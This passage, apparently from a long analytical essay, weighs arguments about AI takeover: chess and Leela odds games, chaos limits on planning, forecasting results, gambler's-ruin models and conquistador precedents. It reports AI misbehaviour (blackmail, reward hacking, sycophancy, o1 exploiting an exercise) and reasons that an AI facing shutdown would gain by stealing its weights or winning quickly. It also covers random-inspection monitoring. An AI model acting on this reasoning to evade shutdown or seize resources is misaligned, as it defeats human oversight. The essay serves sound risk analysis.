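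These openings vary the timing and the technology, but none has the AIs turn out to want what people want, which is one outcome critics think possible. A hundred stories by writers who accepted the four premises would show many routes to takeover, but not what share of all possible futures those routes make up.

Yudkowsky and Soares encourage readers who aren't persuaded to write their own detailed stories. In their experience, optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. They accept that whether either is unrealistic depends on the premises, and say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story.

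### Where the world differs from chess

Critics object that the comparison between chess and AI assumes they share several features. The rules of chess define a win, there are exactly two players, and one player's win is the other's loss. Stockfish is also built only to win.

An AI might not be trying to win anything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people use "goal-directed" to mean several things. A system that always did whatever best served its goal could have a use for every resource in the universe. Grace also imagines a household robot made up of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably without ever looking for a new way to get a tidy house. She thinks customers may prefer systems that are much less goal-directed than the first, much as employers often prefer staff who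 follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't fully explain its premises, and the newsletter Changing Lanes says in its *Book Review* that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. In passages quoted in a longer review, also titled *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that wanting is an effective way of doing. Natural selection favoured ancestors who succeeded at hunting and finding shelter, and it produced creatures full of preferences as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for success to do the same to AIs. The longer review gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that found during a hacking exercise that its target server wasn't running. o1 then started the server in a way that made it hand over the secret text directly.

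Changing Lanes has since pointed to newer evidence against its own objection. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to the author's "punishment", but only 3% of the time when told that a positive judgment would. Evidently, the consequences of a grade influenced which grade they gave. Both this case and o1's suggest that Grace's robot of reflexes is a poor description of current AI. They still fall short of the first premise, which needs an AI that persists for as long as a takeover requires and against everyone who tries to stop it, because o1 was persistent only within a single exercise.

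An AI that pursued a goal persistently might still not come into conflict with people. Unlike in chess, both sides can do well, and an AI that came out ahead might just have more resources than people. The chess comparison fits takeover better than extinction, because AI systems and people can't both control humanity's future. But the AI would still need a reason to take control. Grace notes that people's values also differ from one another, so a small mismatch between an AI's values and theirs need not be disastrous, and that nobody knows how close is close enough. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. The longer review argues instead that a sufficiently capable AI will almost always turn even a slight error into a bad outcome.

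It is also unclear why there should be only two players, since other AIs might take either side. Barnett and colleagues add that there is a long continuum between powerless AIs and AIs that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could simply switch it off, but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people could notice problems and correct them.

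Yudkowsky and Soares compare this hope to raising captive dragons. They write that it wouldn't matter much whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once fully grown they would look at each other, nod and roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer, whereas language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Their evidence comes from systems that could not have won a conflict with humanity, so it bears on whether companies can shape an AI's goals, but is little help in predicting what would happen if an AI with bad goals could win. How big an advantage the AI would need is a separate question, since even the chess engine Stockfish loses if it starts too many pieces down.

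Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to. He would still oppose building one whether the risk was 10% or 90%, so he doesn't think the exact figure matters much.

### What should happen before the end

Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is about evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither today's language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* calls Yudkowsky's record of predictions "pretty mixed", and its first example is a forecast of near-term extinction from nanotechnology. It also admits to deliberately choosing poor predictions.

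Yudkowsky's reply that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points answers only part of this. People who can predict a distant end can usually predict something about the middle too. Climate scientists can't forecast the weather two months ahead, but a projection for 2100 normally comes with projections for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but she can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

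We can sometimes predict how a process will end even when its path is unpredictable. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1/2<sup>60</sup>, or less than one in 10<sup>17</sup>. Physicists can be this confident because they have measured the half-life on other atoms of the same kind. A forecaster of AI takeover likewise doesn't have to predict each step, but does need evidence about the process.

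Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have evidence that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reproduce a list of six items from the book's online appendix, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases are just what one would expect if AIs have alien drives, and not if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all the behaviours on the list are rare and distinctly human. Yudkowsky and Soares discount most of the AIs' good behaviour because companies trained the models over and over until they sounded friendly.

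Giving bad behaviour more weight than good can be reasonable, but only up to a point. Suppose someone has 50% credence in the alien-drives theory. She thinks there is a 90% chance that testers would have found cases like these by now if the theory is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. When they do find them, her credence should rise to 60%. If they had looked and found nothing, it should have fallen to 20%. If a lack of such cases would not have lowered her credence, finding them can't raise it.

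The strength of the evidence also depends on which rival theory it is used against. The six cases count against anyone who thought that nice AIs would be easy to make, but they are much weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues, who regard sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) as plausible future risks and expect companies to correct such faults as they appear.

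Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to expect little warning. They argue that people can test their ideas only before an AI can kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after that point. If they are right, the behavior of weak AIs, whether good or bad, is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would act, and more of the confidence in any prediction of the outcome has to come from theory.

### When an end is easier to predict than its path

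The comparisons with ice and chess suggest five conditions under which someone can predict an end with confidence while knowing little about the path:

| Condition | Melting ice | A game against Stockfish | Takeover by a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something pushes different histories towards the same end | Heat flows from the water into the ice | The program looks for winning moves | Disputed: the AI would need a persistent goal that conflicts with human control |
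| The predicted end covers many detailed outcomes | Any arrangement of liquid water | Any checkmate or resignation | Holds: humanity could lose control in many ways |
| The routes don't share a step that is likely to fail | Holds | Holds against a human player | Disputed: the AI might always need to escape control or defeat rival AIs |
| Similar cases show how strong the push is | People have seen a great deal of ice melt | Stockfish has played many games | Disputed: there is no superintelligence to observe, and weaker AIs may be a poor guide |
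| Nothing interrupts the process first | Somebody could take the ice out | Somebody could switch off the computer | Depends on whether people stop in time |

The prediction that everyone will die is more specific than a prediction of takeover, and a forecaster who makes it needs a further argument to show that the paths lead to everyone dying.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the last condition. They want a treaty that stops the work before anyone builds a superintelligence, which would be like taking the ice out of the water before it melts.

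## Whether chaos limits a superintelligence's plans

In Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, a superintelligence steers, so if people block one route, it finds another. But steering seems to require foresight, and predictions of a chaotic system eventually fail because tiny errors keep growing. Some writers conclude that this limits what any mind can do, however intelligent. If the limit is low, a superintelligence might plan only a little better than people do. The comparison with Stockfish would then be misleading, because a chess program has exact information about its position, which nobody has about the world.

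### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, works out such a cap for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps of at least 5 cm between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls travelling side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference. They then drift apart on the way to the next disk. If R is the radius of a disk and L is the gap between disks, the distance between the two paths after N bounces is at least

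d × (2L/R)<sup>N</sup>

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the distance grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If the balls start 10<sup>−10</sup> metres apart, about the width of an atom, they are 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball is heading for the centre of the next disk, the other will miss the disk. The same calculation applies to a single ball if d is the player's error in aiming it.

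Better equipment helps little. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball by the fourth bounce, and one who is a million times more precise, with errors the size of an atom, loses track of it by the twelfth. In general, the number of bounces a player can track grows only logarithmically with precision, so each millionfold improvement adds just eight or nine bounces, because 5<sup>8.6</sup> is about a million.

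Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle alone would allow errors roughly ten million times smaller than an atom, though the roughness of the steel would limit precision long before that. Even with errors that small, the player could predict only about ten more bounces, so his conclusion hardly changes. A superintelligence could not overcome the limit by reasoning better, because the calculation is simple geometry and the player lacks information about where the ball started.

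### What stays predictable

Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill. They are answering the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intelligence, knowing all forces and positions at one instant, would find nothing uncertain. Such an intelligence would need exact knowledge, but every measurement has some error. Weather simulations, for example, have steadily improved at short-range forecasts, but beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

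Heninger and Johnson caution that in many chaotic systems, such as the weather, the statistics stay predictable even when the details don't. But in some systems the odds themselves shift unpredictably, and others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start.

Heninger and Johnson are most interested in the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically only in some conditions, and they leave open how much this chaos affects what a person does. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page, estimates that where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. If so, an AI could not simulate someone, try out a thousand sentences on the simulation, and pick the one certain to work. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about people,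 as human persuaders do.

This is only slightly reassuring, because persuaders rarely need certainty. A criminal who sends a fraudulent email to 10,000 employees doesn't know who will answer it, but needs only one of them to. The page also says that its authors had not yet checked how well the most capable human brainwashing works, which would be an obvious test.

### People with AI tools against an AI with a plan

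Even if chaos leaves a superintelligence with some advantage, the advantage might be too small to matter. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, makes the most developed argument for this. They accept that AI may come to outperform humans by a wide margin in many fields, but doubt that it could take over.

Their argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A goal is short-term if people can judge the AI's product on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as taking over the world, needs a strategy that unfolds over years and involves many people, and nobody can assess such a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

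Barak and Edelman then argue that the further ahead anyone tries to predict, the less a sophisticated method gains over a simple rule of thumb, until it gains nothing. They conclude that extra intelligence helps a great deal with short-term work and much less with long-term strategy. In their view, people can get most of the benefit of AI from systems with only short-term goals, which could, for instance, find and repair the security holes that a hostile AI would exploit. A hostile AI with long-term goals would therefore face humans equipped with powerful short-term AI, and its remaining advantage would be in strategy, where extra intelligence helps least.

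They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human one, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any. For takeover to follow, they say, some powerful AI would need to have long-term goals, and AIs with such goals would also have to be so much more useful than other AIs in several important fields that anyone who did without them would fall badly behind.

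They also thought that long-range planners would be hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts would get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004% would get through 1,000, so on the longer task the AI would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

Barak and Edelman call their claims more likely true than false. They use "chaotic" loosely, to mean sensitive to small changes. A reader commenting on the essay made the fair point that their conclusion depends on no long-range plan giving an AI a large advantage, while the AI needs to find only one that works.

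### What the Swedish army tests show

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman turn to cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army, which economists had matched to the men's later jobs and earnings:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
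| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Executives and politicians, who make the longest plans, score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and lawyers but generally earn more. Leaders come from well below the top 0.1% of scorers (about three standard deviations above the mean), which is where Barak and Edelman would expect to find them if processing information quickly were the key to leadership.

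AI Impacts objects that a trade-off would explain the figures just as well. If a chief executive also needs charisma, and few people have both charisma and a very high score, companies will accept a lower score to get the charisma. AI Impacts also argues that Barak and Edelman describe the effect of chaos wrongly. It can take great skill to find the best rules of thumb and learn how to use them, so the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall as the future gets harder to predict. The benefit of each extra bit of intelligence does fall. On this view, their argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero, since humans are bad at plenty of things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

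The table also has problems as evidence. Among the chief executives, scores rise with company size, although a larger company presumably means more people to predict and longer plans to make. Medical schools select for high scores, whatever doctors' work later demands. And all these men were within the normal human range, so differences of half a standard deviation between their professions aren't much evidence about a mind far outside that range.

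### Planning without predicting

The argument from chaos, that planning needs prediction and the world is too chaotic to predict, also seems to rule out long plans that people have in fact carried out. People have built railways and eradicated smallpox, and they came to dominate every other large animal on Earth when they could barely forecast the next day's weather. The argument rules out a superintelligence that plans much better than people only if people have already found nearly all the predictability there is.

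Sotala makes the same point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (first written in 2016), in response to the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. Lawrence had argued that uncertainty accumulates so quickly that it places a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Sotala agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. Meteorologists turned weather forecasting from mostly guesswork into a science by finding better theories, though the atmosphere remained as chaotic as before.

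Planners can also avoid chaos. Heninger acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals repeatedly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the part of the table where nobody can predict its path. Heninger takes this to show that chaos limits skill, but if only the score matters, the limit on predicting the ball matters much less than it first appears to.

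If a planner can't avoid a chaotic system, it may be able to keep correcting it. Suppose the pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce, bringing it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow to only about half a millimetre before the next correction, so the ball could stay close to its path for a thousand bounces. Without nudges, a launch that precise would fail by the fourth bounce. To plan all thousand bounces from the launch, the player would need an initial error so small that, in metres, it would have about 700 zeros after the decimal point.

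Engineers call this feedback control, and it often takes very little intelligence. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, even though the motor has no information about which way the pendulum is leaning. AI Impacts notes that even the weather is partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, if someone adjusts the effort daily as the uncertainty grows. An AI that thought and acted much faster than people could make many corrections in the time people took to make one.

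However, a planner that relies on feedback has to keep watching and intervening, and people might notice or block each intervention. An AI that set a long plan in motion and then lost contact with the world could not repair the plan. Feedback also can't undo an irreversible mistake, just as a pinball player can't save a ball that has already dropped between the flippers.

Chaos makes things harder for the defenders too. A government that wants to stop an AI can't foresee all the effects of its precautions and may not know what the AI is trying to do. But unpredictability can also help a defender who uses it deliberately. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) notes that a much more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy but not its opponent's random choices. If inspectors examine one in ten of an AI's actions, chosen by a random process that the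 AI can't observe or influence, they have an 88% chance of examining at least one of 20 forbidden actions. This works only if they can recognize a forbidden action. Barak adds that the more intelligent player may have strategies its opponent doesn't know exist.

### What has changed since 2022

When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Companies now rely on it heavily, and AI systems carry out much longer tasks. Barak himself gives the example of an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. He writes that this model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans".

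That counts against the prediction that AIs would be hard to train for long tasks, but much less against the claim about strategy. Under the 2022 definition, refuting a conjecture is a short-term goal however long the refutation is, because mathematicians can check the result as soon as it is finished. Nothing chaotic happens in between, and no rival is trying to interfere.

Barak now puts more weight on a different reason for hope. He thinks that when current models misbehave, their misbehavior is connected to the task they were given, such as following the letter of an instruction and ignoring its purpose. He doesn't see them secretly pursuing unrelated aims, so he thinks people can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. He accepts that this could change as models become more capable.

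Forecasting competitions test more directly whether humans are near the limit of what anyone can predict. Sotala cites an early result from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 15 years studying experts' long-range political forecasts and found them no better than those of newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They pointed out that it was a matter of luck at conception that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were boys. If all three had been girls, history would have taken another course, and nobody can work out which.

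Tetlock later found that "superforecasters", the people with the best records in his tournaments, could do better, at least over months. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. (Sotala gives the second figure as 100 days.) If errors in human affairs grew as they do in pinball, and ordinary forecasters were already close to the limit, predicting that much further ahead would have taken an enormous gain in precision. The superforecasters did so with the same news as everyone else, mostly by thinking more carefully. So for ordinary forecasters, at least, chaos was not the main obstacle.

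AI systems have now roughly caught up with the superforecasters. In tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professional human forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times.

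The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. This result is weaker than it looks, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the comparison with them relies on extrapolation. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, who writes for the human superforecasting business Good Judgment, also objects that the AIs are answering completely different questions from the superforecasters. For some questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis by Dominus (2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten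 that price.

These results show very fast progress up to the level of the best humans, but not yet beyond it. If the limit lies just above human skill, the AIs' scores should soon level off. Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the odds at about 70–30 that they will keep improving until they are far ahead of the best humans. Daniel Reeves suspects instead that most of the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and film earnings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results uncertain, with salary caps and evenly matched teams. He adds that good forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions as the markets did from sport.

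Even so, Alexander expects only a modest improvement over markets. He makes three rough estimates of how well the best possible AI could forecast, based on earlier advances such as the one from human to computer chess. If a market gave an event a 50% chance and the event happened, the best possible AI would, by his estimates, have given it between 54% and 62% on average. That advantage would be worth a lot to an investor, but it is far short of the certainty of Laplace's intelligence.

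An AI attempting a takeover, however, could intervene in events, which forecasters in these competitions don't do. It could adapt to what it failed to predict, just as someone who can't predict whether a door will open can try the handle and, if the door is locked, look for a window.

### Plans that chaos rules out and plans that it doesn't

Chaos rules out one kind of takeover story. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something to its operator that makes him use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person he meets. This sets off a chain of events that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic. The same goes for any plan that needs a particular person to react in an exact way weeks later, with no chance to adjust if he doesn't.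 But AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such stories.

Sable's plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires little exact foresight. Someone who releases a contagious virus doesn't have to know who will infect whom, and Sable's copies can watch what happens and respond. Collecting money and computing power, keeping spare copies, and trying many approaches at once also require little exact foresight. Gradual disempowerment requires no plan, and neither does the kind of disaster that Barak now thinks most likely if AI goes badly. He calls it a "hot mess", in which many smaller harms combine, much as several countries entered the First World War without any of them intending a long global conflict.

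Chaos would matter most to an AI at the beginning, before it had spare copies or resources of its own. At that stage one unlucky discovery, such as an engineer happening to check a log that revealed its activity, could end the attempt before the AI could correct anything. Later it might survive many such accidents, depending on how far ahead of its opponents it was.

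## How large an advantage must be before luck stops mattering

Luck often decides a chess game between two equal players, but it almost never saves a beginner from a grandmaster. Chess federations measure the gap between players with Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

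E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. The stronger player expects 0.64 with a 100-point advantage, 0.91 with 400 points and 0.99 with 800. An expected score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so the weaker player's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

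The formula is less reliable for very large gaps. In Blass's *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a forum thread from October 2025, one contributor calculates that a player 600 points weaker should score about 3%, perhaps by winning one game in 50. He doubts he could do that himself and notes that the system wasn't designed for gaps that large. Luck may therefore matter even less in very unequal games than the formula suggests.

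A superintelligence might be so much better at planning than people that no rating scale could usefully compare them. But it would start with far fewer resources, since people would control the armies, the power stations and the computers it ran on. Chess gives some idea of how far skill can offset such a disadvantage, because a strong player can "give odds" by starting without a piece.

### Chess engines that start a piece down

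Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine about as strong as Stockfish. Its developers have set up versions that start without a knight, a rook or a queen, and these have played some of the world's best human players. Blitz chess gives each player a few minutes for the whole game, while classical chess gives each an hour or more.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
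| Knight | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | Classical | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had nearly the same rating but very different results. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), in March 2024 Navara played an early version that used a regular network. By the time Liang played in December, the developers had trained a network specifically for games with a missing piece. The early version was already far better than any human at ordinary chess, but it wasn't yet good at playing with a piece missing.

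Time to think made an even bigger difference. Benjamin was 60 and rated 2473 when he won his match in January 2025. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* gives Leela a rating of over 3,600. Against an opponent with that rating, Benjamin would expect to score only about one point in every 650 games on equal terms. With an extra knight and an hour on his clock, he scored 4.5 out of 8. The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, and Leela examined only 20,000 positions per move in this match. Much stronger players than Benjamin have lost badly at blitz. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) reports that Nakamura scored 12.5% in 16 blitz games, and that other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

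Nakamura then played a match in which Leela started each game without a rook. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura did somewhat better than he had when Leela gave up a knight, but was surprised to lose the match at all.

The largest test at classical time limits took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, starting without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, performing at a rating of about 2321. Against elite players in blitz, it had performed at 2909 with the same handicap. In rook-odds games, the extra thinking time seems to be worth nearly 600 rating points to the human side, enough to raise an expected score from 0.5 to 0.97.

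The humans who won in Jerusalem mostly did so by simplifying the position. Benjamin won his first two games in a similar way, using closed, symmetrical pawn formations, which engines have long played badly. Leela did best when it kept the board complicated until its opponent overlooked something. By one measure of accuracy, based on Stockfish's judgment of each move, the humans who won in Jerusalem scored at least 97%, and some who scored 90% or more still lost.

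In chess, a material advantage can still outweigh an engine's greater skill if the human is good enough and has enough time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess, its engine, Leela, would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and about 2600 if it started without a knight. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2800 should score about 0.91 points per game against Leela without a rook. In 2026 the project offered a $300 prize to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over a long series of blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that after masters and grandmasters had played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, only Xiong had come out ahead. He lost more games than he won on his first day.

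People tend to underestimate what skill can do from a bad position. The engine's developers write that when they started the project, nobody imagined it would beat grandmasters by wide margins while playing a rook down. In Blass's thread, a month before the Jerusalem event, another contributor wrote that with more than a knight's handicap, "the computer is toast no matter how strong it is". He could still be right about classical chess against the very best human players, since none of them played in Jerusalem.

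An AI attempting a takeover would have some advantages that Leela lacks. If it thought and acted much faster than people, they would always be short of time, as in blitz chess, while it could play at its own pace. It could also persuade or pay people to join its side, which Leela can't do with its opponent's pieces. On the other hand, Leela without a rook still has 15 of its 16 pieces, while an AI confined to a company's computers would start with almost nothing of its own. An AI could rehearse a takeover only in simulation, whereas Leela's odds-giving versions had played more than a million games online by December 2025, and Kaufman chooses their openings partly by how well they have worked against humans.

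### How small advantages add up

A struggle for control might go on until one side has nothing left, rather than ending after a fixed number of games like a chess match. In that case, even a slight advantage in each round can add up to near-certain victory. Mathematicians call the simplest model of this the gambler's ruin.

Suppose an AI and its human opponents share N units of something they both need, such as computing power. In each round, the AI wins one unit with probability p or loses one with probability q = 1 − p. If it starts with i units, its chance of ending up with all of them is

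P = (1 − (q/p)<sup>i</sup>) / (1 − (q/p)<sup>N</sup>)

To see where this comes from, write P(i) for the AI's chance when it has i units. After one round it will have either one more or one fewer, so P(i) = p × P(i+1) + q × P(i−1). Rearranging this shows that each further unit adds q/p times as much to the AI's chance as the previous unit did. The formula adds up these gains and scales them so that 0 units give no chance and N units give certainty. (If p is exactly 50%, every unit is worth the same and the chance is just i/N.)

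With 100 units in all, the AI's chance of winning everything is:

| Chance of winning each round | Starting with 1 unit | 3 units | 10 units | 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 51% | 4% | 12% | 34% | 71% |
| 55% | 18% | 45% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 33% | 70% | 98% | over 99.99% |

A 55% chance of winning each round is an advantage of only 35 Elo points, which two chess players might not notice in a dozen games. Yet an AI with this advantage would almost never lose if it started with 30 units. If it started with one, it would lose more than four times out of five, usually because of a few unlucky early rounds.

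If an AI has a 55% chance of winning each round, the size of its opponent hardly matters. Starting with 10 units, it has an 87% chance of winning the contest whether the humans hold 90 units or 9 million, because its losses usually come early. Against 90 units, its defeats take about 100 rounds on average and its victories about 870. So humanity's greater resources would not protect it in a contest like this if it were slightly more likely to lose each round, though they would delay a defeat.

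Elo ratings can be used to estimate how large an advantage must be. If the opponent has many units, the AI's chance of losing is about (q/p)<sup>i</sup>, or 10<sup>−iD/400</sup>, where i is the number of units the AI starts with and D is its rating advantage in each round. Because i and D are multiplied together, a large value of one can make up for a small value of the other. Once their product reaches 800, the humans win by luck only about one time in 100. An AI could reach 800 with 23 units and a 35-point advantage, or with two units and a 400-point advantage.

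Luck also matters more when each round has higher stakes. If the AI with 10 units and a 55% chance of winning each round staked 10 units in every round, its chance of winning everything would fall from 87% to 21%. An AI that tried to seize control in one move would be relying on a single large round, so it would want much better odds than 55%.

The model gives the AI the same chance in every round, but an AI that gained computing power might become more capable, and opponents who noticed it might unite. The model also has only two sides, a fixed supply of resources, and no bargaining. Its most important omission may be an off switch. Suppose people also have a 1% chance in every round of finding the AI and shutting it down completely. The AI with 10 units and a 55% chance per round then wins everything about 0.1% of the time instead of 87%. Even an AI that wins 90% of rounds, and would otherwise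 be almost certain to win everything, succeeds only 32% of the time, because it still needs more than 100 rounds.

An AI that could be shut down would therefore have a strong reason to win quickly or to first make shutdown impossible, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story when it steals its own weights. Once it had copies that nobody could find, the ordinary formula would be more accurate.

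### The conquistadors

Very small forces have sometimes taken over much larger societies. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Aztecs' encounter with guns, and Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) compares three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire. Afonso de Albuquerque planned to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could shut others out of the trade. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers but had completed the plan by 1513. Portugal was tiny, and Europe had no obvious technological advantage over India, China or the Middle East at the time.

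If these are good precedents, an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined. It might need only better weapons in a few areas, better plans, and a willingness to break agreements. Pizarro, for instance, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in an ambush while an Inca army of about 40,000 men was camped nearby. He collected an enormous ransom in gold, then had Atahualpa executed anyway.

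Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, credits Cortés's capture of Tenochtitlán in 1521 as much to smallpox, which had killed thousands in the city, as to military resources and strategy. Neither side had planned the epidemic, so for the Spaniards it was mostly luck, and Cortés might have failed without it. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for centuries. But he was capturing ports, which is much easier than conquering empires.

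Local allies mattered too. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes how the Spanish exploited conflicts among the Incas to form alliances before taking Cuzco. According to the book, historians usually attribute the two conquests to several causes, including divisions inside both empires and Spanish boldness, firearms and horses. A count of a few hundred Spaniards greatly understates the force that won. In the gambler's model, the Spanish side had far more than one unit by the time of the decisive battles. The comparison still has some use, because an AI might recruit human allies in the same way. But a takeover of this kind depends on whether the larger side is divided, as well as on how clever the smaller side is.

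Another problem is that Kokotajlo's three cases are all successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. If 30 expeditions each had a 10% chance of success, about three would succeed, and anyone who studied only those three would find the conquerors' methods very impressive. Measuring the Europeans' advantage would require counting the failures as well. Cortés himself nearly failed in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlán and killed hundreds of his men.

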